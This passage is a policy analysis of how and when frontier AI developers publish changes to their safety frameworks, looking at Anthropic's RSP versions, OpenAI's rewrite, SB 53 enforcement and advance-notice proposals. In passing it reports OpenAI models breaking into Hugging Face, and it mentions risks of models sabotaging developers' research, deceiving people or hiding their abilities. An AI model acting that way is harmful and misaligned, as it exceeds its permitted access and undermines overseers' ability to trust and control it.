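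An outsider who has both versions can then compare the texts. Anthropic provides a redline, a copy with the changes marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. Its policy page lists none for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite. To compare that version with 2.2, a reader has to look for each of the old commitments in the new text, where it may be in another section, in weaker language, or missing.

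Footnotes and definitions need as much attention as the main text. The only substantive change in Anthropic's version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, was in a footnote. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people whom ASL-3 security had to stop. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision and argued that the models and threats in question did not warrant protection against either group. The change still loosened the standard, and it took effect eight days before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

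A change that loosens a framework so close to a launch deserves a closer look, because the developer may have needed it to launch. The dates can't prove this, since a company that revises its framework every month or so and launches models nearly as often will sometimes do both within two weeks by chance.

Comparing a developer's different accounts of the same change also helps. On its policy page, Anthropic wrote that neither of the two main edits in version 3.1 significantly changed the policy's substance. In the changelog, it repeated that judgment but added that one edit "involves some substantive changes". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. That section lists the new thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons, as well as changes to how Anthropic reports risks.

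### The missing adoption date

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The changelog gives the date each version took effect, but not the date the board approved it.

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its voluntary policy on February 24, 2026. If that policy counts as its framework under SB 53, and the 30 days start when the board approves a change, then publication was on time only if the board approved version 3.0 on or after January 25. There is no sign that the board approved it earlier, but the public documents don't rule that out.

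Internal dates occasionally become public. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of the company's former safety goals, includes a goal "as set on" February 19, 2026. Anthropic first published its safety roadmap five days later, with version 3.0, so it had apparently settled this goal before publication.

The gap was longer for Anthropic's policy on how employees can report violations. Anthropic released a new version internally in February 2026 and published it on March 24, between 24 and 51 days later, depending on the day in February. If this policy were part of Anthropic's framework under SB 53 and the changes were material, Anthropic would have met the deadline only if it had made them on or after February 22. The policy may well fall outside the framework, so the gap is not good evidence of a violation, but it does show that a developer can start using a new safety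 document weeks before publishing it.

An outsider can best prove late publication by finding a dated document, such as a transparency report, in which the developer already applies the new rule. If a developer uses a new threshold in a report dated March 4 but publishes the changed framework only in May, it published the framework late, whatever day its board voted.

It is even harder to detect when a developer reinterprets its framework without changing the text. Anthropic's policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and the changelog covers only changes to the text. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced some of the test tasks named in its policy, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. It also disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Outsiders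 learned of both because Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and published the results.

Version 3.4 also commits Anthropic to an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer with access to board minutes could compare the date of each vote with the date of publication, but the clause doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the results.

Giving an outside reviewer access to internal information doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public information and kept the right to redact it. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could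 help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected METR's findings.

Outsiders can't check whether a developer met the EU deadline, because the developer notifies the AI Office privately and the Code doesn't require either of them to publish the date. Even if the developer publishes the same text on its website, readers can't tell whether the AI Office received it within five business days of confirmation.

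### Revisions since January 2026

The table gives Anthropic's own publication dates. "Open" means the date or other detail still needs tracing, not that the company made no change.

| Revision | Took effect | Published | Days between | Known launch nearby | Direction | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic policy, version 3.0 | February 24 | February 24 | 0 | Claude Opus 4.6, at least 14 days earlier | Mixed, with a major loosening | Yes, in detail |
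| Version 3.1 | April 2 | April 2 | 0 | Open | Narrows one threshold | Yes |
| Version 3.2 | April 29 | April 29 | 0 | Open | Tightening | Describes the change but gives no reason |
| Version 3.3 | May 26 | May 26 | 0 | Claude Mythos 5, probably 14 days later | Probably loosening | One phrase |
| Version 3.4 | July 8 | Open | Open | Open | Mixed | Yes, for most changes |
| OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework | Open | May 28 | Open | Open | New document | Yes, legal requirements |
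| OpenAI Preparedness Framework rewrite | Open | Announced August 18; text open | Open | Open | Tightening in practice | Yes, in outline |
| Google DeepMind | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Meta | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| xAI | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework made the largest change. The company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections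 would set the pace.

Anthropic kept some conditional commitments, such as delaying development if it can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors. It also added regular public risk reports, some with outside review. The public gets more information about Anthropic's risks, but Anthropic has more freedom to go ahead despite them.

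On February 10, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, though it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that contained the threshold with version 3.0. The timing could suggest that Anthropic dropped a commitment that was about to bind it, but the February 10 statement also came with a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its developers' work, and version 3.0 made broader risk reports a regular requirement. Outsiders could know all of this on the day the policy changed, so they could debate Anthropic's motives without guessing what the new text contained.

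Anthropic changed the threshold for automated research again in two later versions. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress in AI capabilities. Version 3.0 could be read as meaning that AI had doubled researchers' productivity. Anthropic ruled out that reading in version 3.1, which makes the threshold harder to cross because doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. In version 3.4's example, models normally improve ninefold in a year, counting both computing power and better algorithms, so doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement.

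Version 3.4 also covers the case in which AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. If progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to normal, then AI has doubled the rate of progress, but the observed rate hasn't changed. Anthropic decided that this doesn't cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect progress that is about to accelerate sharply. That aim is reasonable, but the decision settles an open question in a way that gives Anthropic more freedom.

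The threshold matters for models that Anthropic assessed soon afterward. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of July 15, a week after version 3.4 took effect. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from these models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. That doesn't show that the July change altered the result. Finding out would require applying the old and new wording to the same models, and much of the necessary evidence is confidential.

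Version 3.4 makes smaller changes that loosen some requirements and tighten others. Anthropic now has to give unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all those with regular clearance, so fewer people inside the company can check them. But it also has to disclose, in general terms, when it redacts a public report.

In version 3.3, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Under version 3.4, a model meets the threshold if it can functionally replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In 2025, the test was whether a model could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. The newer test seems harder to meet, which suggests that Anthropic loosened the threshold at some point, probably in version 3.3. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) covers the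 launch of Claude Mythos 5, which seems to have happened on June 9, two weeks after version 3.3 took effect.

Version 3.2 clearly tightens Anthropic's policy. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic described the changes in one sentence and didn't explain why it made them. The missing explanation would be a problem under SB 53 if the policy were the statutory framework, because the law requires a justification for any material change, even one that strengthens the framework.

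Anthropic's frequent revisions also show how the 30-day rule could confuse readers, because a developer that used all the time allowed could publish a version of its framework after replacing it. Version 3.2 took effect 27 days after version 3.1, and version 3.3 followed 27 days later. The 30th day after version 3.1 took effect was Saturday, May 2, so under California's rule for weekends the deadline would have been Monday, May 4. If the 30-day rule had applied and Anthropic had waited until then, it would have published version 3.1 five days after version 3.2 replaced it.

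### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI's 2026 changes are harder to date because it announced a rewrite and new practices, apparently without issuing a new numbered version at the same time. On August 18, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was also isolating its research systems more strictly and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Constantin estimated that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing.

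Two weeks later, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had met the Critical cybersecurity threshold "under our Preparedness Framework". That sentence linked to the April 2025 announcement of version 2, so OpenAI seems to have still been using the old threshold on September 1. The link is weak evidence, since OpenAI could have forgotten to update it, but it fits the company's statement that the new version was still in preparation.

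OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, gives early guidelines for the structured safety arguments that the company thought developers should have before continuing a frontier training run. OpenAI said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". It published *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18, 92 days after announcing the rewrite. That document describes several practices as already in place, including frontier training without live internet access and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff. It is unclear whether the document amends the Preparedness Framework, replaces part of it, or only explains how OpenAI works.

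The answer affects the 30-day deadline. If OpenAI wrote the new practices into internal protocols in September, it arguably modified its framework then and had to publish the modified version in October. If it was only trying them out, it may not have modified the framework yet. The public can see that OpenAI's practices became stricter, but can't tell what day they became part of its framework.

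### What developers promise about timing

Anthropic has slightly weakened its promise about when it will publish changes. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it committed to update the public version before any change took effect. In version 3.4, it promises to share the new text "prior to or on its effective date".

Anthropic doesn't mention this edit in its changelog entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4, so it probably made the change in the rewrite that produced version 3.0. Anthropic promises to record "the differences from the prior draft" in its changelog, but the entry for version 3.0 is only two sentences long and refers readers to a separate post for a summary.

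Going by its own dates, Anthropic has kept the newer promise. It announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, and the policy page gives matching dates for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. The publication date of version 3.4 still needs confirming. The new wording describes what Anthropic was already doing in May 2025, when it published version 2.2 on the day it took effect. That was questionable under the older promise, unless Anthropic posted the text some hours before it began to apply.

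The newer promise is much stricter than the 30-day rule because it doesn't allow Anthropic to apply a new version before the public can read it. But it doesn't guarantee any time for objections. Anthropic also chooses the effective date, so it can always set it to the publication date. The promise then means only that staff won't start following the new text early, which outsiders can't check. The promise covers the voluntary policy but not the separate California framework, and whether a promise of this kind is legally binding is a separate question.

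OpenAI has been less specific. It called the Preparedness Framework "a living document" that it expected to keep updating when it announced version 2, and wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework that it would continue to "use and evolve" the older document. Neither statement commits it to a date for publishing changes. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. Someone investigating a change would want the minutes of all three.

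OpenAI still came closer to giving advance notice than Anthropic did, because it announced its rewrite in August. But people had not seen the wording, so they could object only to the idea of a rewrite. Anthropic published complete texts but left no time to comment on them. The promises of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI remain unresolved for now, as do their entries in the table.

### Complaints and enforcement

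The best-known complaint under SB 53 concerns compliance with a framework, not late publication. In February 2026, the Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The framework requires safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

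OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work on its own for long periods. The dispute was over how to read wording that had not changed. The Midas Project could date OpenAI's explanation to the launch because it appeared in the safety report released with the model. But the Midas Project could not tell whether OpenAI had always read the passage this way or had adopted the reading for this model. No state action on the complaint has become public.

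The Hugging Face break-in concerned a different part of the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reported that the incident did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. The company then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI's requested changes deal with monitoring and security, and would not shorten the 30-day deadline for publishing a changed framework.

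California sued OpenAI over the break-in on November 16, 2026. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported the attorney general's allegation that the company had endangered the public. The complaint cites unfair-competition and nuisance law. Its caption and introduction don't mention SB 53 or accuse OpenAI of publishing a framework change late.

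The attorney general could still use a breach of SB 53 to support the unfair-competition claim without suing under SB 53, because California courts allow such claims to rest on violations of other laws. The allegations that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public resemble two of SB 53's prohibitions, but the state can pursue them under the older unfair-competition law without deciding which document was OpenAI's framework under SB 53.

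The absence of penalties for late publication is weak evidence that developers have met the deadline. California's rule has been in force for only eleven months, New York's and Illinois's don't apply yet, and outsiders rarely have enough information to make a complaint. The attorney general can demand internal records but may not get them quickly. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, the state could have similar trouble getting the board minutes it would need to prove when a developer changed its framework.

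## Whether the law should require notice before a change takes effect

Requiring advance notice would stop a developer from loosening its framework and launching a model under the new text before outsiders could read it. The main drawback is delay, which is hard to justify for changes that make a framework stricter, so the most plausible rule would apply only to changes that loosen it. None of the four jurisdictions has such a rule. Developers can already bind themselves to give notice, and New York's new AI office could probably require a limited form of it, but most of the legal changes proposed in 2026 deal with other problems.

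### What a waiting period would add

Advance notice lets outsiders object while a change is still easy to reverse. Suppose a developer plans to redefine "novice" so that no model could meet its biological-weapons threshold. A researcher who reads the draft could point this out, and the board could correct the definition before anyone relied on it. If the researcher first sees the new text four weeks after a launch, correcting the mistake may mean withdrawing a model that customers already use.

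It is hard to know how often developers would change their plans because of objections. They would have no duty to respond, and so far they have given outsiders few chances to object before a change takes effect. Anthropic, for example, published at least four versions of its policy in 2026 on the day they took effect.

Notice would also make it harder to change a framework to suit a particular model. If tests on February 26 show that a model has crossed a threshold, a developer that plans to launch it on March 4 can currently raise the threshold before the launch. If the law required a week's notice, a change announced after the tests would not take effect in time. The developer would have to add the safeguard required at that threshold or postpone the launch. It could still raise the threshold months earlier as a precaution, but it would then have to defend the change in public before it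 knew the model's final score.

If developers had to publish each change on the day it takes effect, outsiders could already compare each launch with the framework in force. The case for a waiting period therefore depends on whether time to object and protection against last-minute changes justify the extra burden.

### The costs, and how far a narrower rule avoids them

A waiting period for every change would delay urgent improvements, such as a stricter test for a filter that users have learned to bypass. Delaying only changes that loosen a framework would mostly solve this problem.

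But the law would then need to distinguish changes that loosen a framework from those that tighten it. It could treat a change as loosening if the new text permits any release or use of a model that the old text forbade. Raising a threshold, for example, would count as loosening.

The rule would work less well in other cases. A developer that replaced an outside test with a stricter internal one would have to wait, because the new framework would let it release a model that no outsider had tested. Large rewrites usually loosen some requirements and tighten others, as Anthropic's version 3.4 did. A developer could adopt the stricter parts immediately and hold back the rest, but only if the two don't depend on each other. The law could instead let developers judge whether a revision was looser overall, but they would then have an obvious reason to call their revisions neutral.

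A developer may urgently need to loosen its framework, for example if the only laboratory that can run a required test closes just before the developer needs to release a security fix. An emergency exception would cover this, but the developer would initially decide what counts as an emergency. Requiring it to inform a regulator the same day would make a false claim of an emergency easier to discover, though probably not before the release.

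Notice can also reveal a company's plans. A developer that announces a new rule for models with strong biological capabilities probably expects to have such a model soon. Competitors could adjust their own launch dates, and if the change removes a safeguard, attackers would learn about it beforehand. Developers that revise their frameworks every month or so would reveal less, because outsiders couldn't easily match a revision to a model.

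The law could also let developers redact the notice or give it only to a regulator. In the EU, notice to the regulator would reveal little new, because developers must already notify the Commission when a model reaches the AI Act's computing threshold. However, a waiting period is largely meant to let the public object, and private notice would prevent that.

A more serious worry is that requiring advance notice would lead developers to promise less. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that an earlier version of SB 53 set no particular standards for developers' plans, and the three state laws as enacted don't either. A developer that can't quickly withdraw a commitment has a reason not to make it, and it could lawfully choose a threshold that its models won't reach for years.

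Supporters of notice can answer that developers already have to publish and justify a withdrawal within 30 days, so they already face the embarrassment. Requiring notice would add only a wait. That wait would matter little for most of the year, but it could matter a lot just before a launch, and a company's lawyers will have that case in mind when they review a draft framework. A notice requirement therefore seems likely to make frameworks somewhat less ambitious.

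Developers could also make their promises vaguer so that they could change their practices without amending the text. The 30-day rule already gives them a reason to do this, and requiring advance notice would give them a stronger one. Preventing it would take a rule about what frameworks contain, such as New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail".

Legislators might also prefer to wait for evidence. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others describes a dilemma in which regulating AI too early can entrench ineffective policies, while regulating late can leave society exposed to serious risks. There is no public case of a developer using the 30 days to launch a model under an unpublished framework, though outsiders would have trouble detecting one. Legislators could start by requiring developers to publish the date they adopted each change, which would provide the missing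 evidence without delaying anything.

### A promise in the developer's own framework

A developer can bind itself to give advance notice without any new law. The framework must already describe how the developer updates it, and that description could include a promise to publish every change before it takes effect. If the developer broke the promise, the attorney general could seek a penalty for failure to comply with the framework. Publishing within 30 days would be no defence, because the 30-day clause does not excuse a developer from a stricter commitment.

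The promise on timing has to be in a document that counts as a framework under the statute. Anthropic's promise is in its voluntary policy, which Anthropic could argue doesn't count.

A developer whose framework promises 14 days' notice of every change could try to avoid giving that notice by deleting the promise. Suppose its board deletes the promise on March 1 and drops an outside test in the same vote. The deletion is itself a change to the framework, and the promise was in force when the board voted, so the developer has to publish the deletion and wait 14 days before relying on it. After that, it can go back to publishing changes up to 30 days after making them.

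Courts have treated government rules similarly. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a regulation protecting the Watergate special prosecutor bound the executive branch while it remained in force, even though the attorney general could have revoked it. A court might reason the same way about a company's framework, but *Nixon* wouldn't settle the matter because it concerned a government regulation.

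How much warning a developer's promise of notice guarantees depends on its wording. A promise to give notice of changes to "thresholds and safeguards" might not cover deletion of the promise itself, which is neither a threshold nor a safeguard. A promise to publish changes the same day gives almost no warning, since the developer could publish the deletion of that promise at nine o'clock and make an unannounced change at ten.

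The framework's wording can also affect whether an unannounced change takes effect. If the framework only promises notice, failing to give it is one breach, but the change may still take effect, and a launch under the new text may be lawful. If the framework provides that no change takes effect until 14 days after publication, the old text still applies, and a launch that departs from it is a separate breach.

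Even a well-drafted promise to give advance notice has limited force. The state AI laws allow fines but do not provide for cancelling the change, and a developer might risk a $1 million penalty rather than delay a major launch by two weeks. The promise is also voluntary, and the prospect of a penalty for breaking it gives developers a reason not to make it.

### What New York's AI office could require

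Section 1429 of S8828, the New York State Senate bill that amended the RAISE Act, lets the state's AI office adopt rules to implement the Act. The office may also "consider additional reporting or publication requirements", such as having developers send it their frameworks, if it determines that they would help safety and transparency.

The office could probably use this power to require private notice of a change before it takes effect. The Act sets no deadline for sending frameworks to the office, so a rule requiring developers to send them a week in advance would not contradict it. The Act's penalties cover a failure to "transmit a compliant document" that the Act requires, which arguably includes documents required by rules made under the Act.

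Such a notice might not stay private. The Act exempts incident reports and assessments of internal-use risks from New York's freedom of information law, but the exemption doesn't mention frameworks. A journalist could therefore request a changed framework once the office had it. To withhold any of it, the office would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

The office would find it harder to require public notice. The legislature gave developers thirty days to publish a changed framework, and a rule requiring publication before the change takes effect would eliminate that period. The office could argue that "additional" publication requirements necessarily go beyond those in the Act. A developer could reply that adding a requirement is different from shortening a deadline, and could cite *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which New York's highest court struck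 down a state council's smoking restrictions because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature.

The developer seems to have the better argument if the rule covers the framework itself. The office might avoid the conflict by requiring a different document, such as a short public statement that the developer plans to loosen its framework, while leaving developers thirty days to publish the full text and justification. The office would probably exceed its powers by declaring that an unannounced change had no effect, because section 1429 covers reporting and publication, not which version of a framework binds the developer.

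The office can also recommend updates to the Act in the annual report it must send to the governor and legislative leaders starting January 1, 2028.

### Minimum standards set by a state

S10456, a bill that Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in the New York State Senate on May 15, 2026, would require the same office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 1, 2028. The standards would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and the office would review them every year. The bill has no rule on when developers must disclose changes. But a framework must cover how the developer updates it, so the office could arguably set a standard requiring notice of changes that loosen the framework.

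Minimum standards would make advance notice less important, because a developer could not lawfully loosen its framework below them. Suppose the state required a filter for every model that at least doubles novices' success at certain laboratory tasks. A developer whose own threshold was 1.5 times could raise it to 2 times but not to 3, so notice would matter only for changes between 1.5 and 2. If the state instead required a filter only for models that multiply success by at least ten, most loosening changes would still be lawful, and notice would matter almost as much as it does now.

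Standards would also give people outside the developer a say. Under S10456, the office would have to follow New York's administrative procedure law and seek comments from academics, civil society, developers and the attorney general while drafting the standards. The public would therefore get advance notice of proposed requirements, which it can't count on when a developer revises its own framework. But developers might treat the minimum as sufficient and drop any stricter commitments. Outsiders would still need prompt publication to check whether a changed framework met the standards.

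California is considering similar standards. In *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on September 18, 2026, Governor Newsom asked the state's Government Operations Agency for advice on placing independent verification organizations inside large developers, having frameworks independently verified, creating a "kill switch" for models and widening the definition of reportable incidents. He did not ask about the timing of framework changes.

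The agency's report came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state rather than the companies set baseline standards, and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends a power to limit the use of AI systems that design their own successors. The governor's list of recommendations doesn't include a new deadline for disclosing framework changes.

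Two of the ideas could still affect timing indirectly. If a verifier had to approve a framework before a developer could use it, and the same rule applied to revisions, the verifier would see every change in advance. That would be a form of private notice, except that the verifier could also reject the change. Its value would depend on how independent the verifier was. The report leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays verifiers, according to Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026).

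The other idea is the shutdown power. Johnson (2026) reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that state officials could use it when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. They could stop a dangerous model even if the developer had loosened its framework to permit that model.

OpenAI's August request to strengthen SB 53 would not affect timing either. According to Constantin, the incidents that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor for were also narrow, limited to conduct that could get past another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

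Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start work with the legislature in January on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers, which gives supporters of advance notice an opportunity to propose it. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that California bills usually take effect the following January, and that adding an urgency clause to bring a law into force sooner requires a two-thirds vote. A notice requirement passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would therefore apply from January 2028.

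### Federal bills and preemption

Congress could set a national timing rule or prevent states from setting their own, which is known as preemption. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the draft would block state laws on AI model development for three years and require large developers to have plans for addressing risks before they release new models. That requirement wouldn't by itself make developers give notice when they change their plans.

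The same representatives turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The act would create a "uniform national standard" for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) explains that a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days for each of three sets of rules, including one setting minimum requirements for frameworks and one defining which framework changes are material. The definition would determine which changes developers have to disclose, not when, but it would fill a gap in the state laws. It would also make any future notice rule easier to enforce, because developers could no longer decide for themselves what "material" means.

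Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, to let the federal government block unsafe models and to override state AI laws. A power to block a model would protect the public more directly than notice of a framework change, if the government learned of the danger in time.

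Federal preemption could also lock in the present rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a June 2026 blueprint from a frontier developer, apparently OpenAI, that would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and preempt the states. If Congress copied their 30-day clause, no state could require earlier disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes using SB 53 as the federal standard and quotes Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough."

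If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, state penalties would no longer back developers' own promises to give notice. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, large developers would still have to comply with their frameworks, so a promise to give notice could remain legally binding.

### Revising the EU Code

The EU could introduce advance notice with a small edit to the Code, requiring signatories to send the AI Office each framework update five business days before confirming it, instead of up to five business days after. The AI Office could then ask questions before the developer made a final decision. The AI Office would still have no veto over the framework, and the public would learn nothing unless the drafters also strengthened the duty to publish.

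Under the AI Act, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate reviews of codes of practice, and the first could come in mid-2027. But the Commission can't force signatories to accept a waiting period, because a developer that objected could withdraw from the Code. To bind every developer of the most advanced models, the EU would have to put the notice requirement in the AI Act itself.
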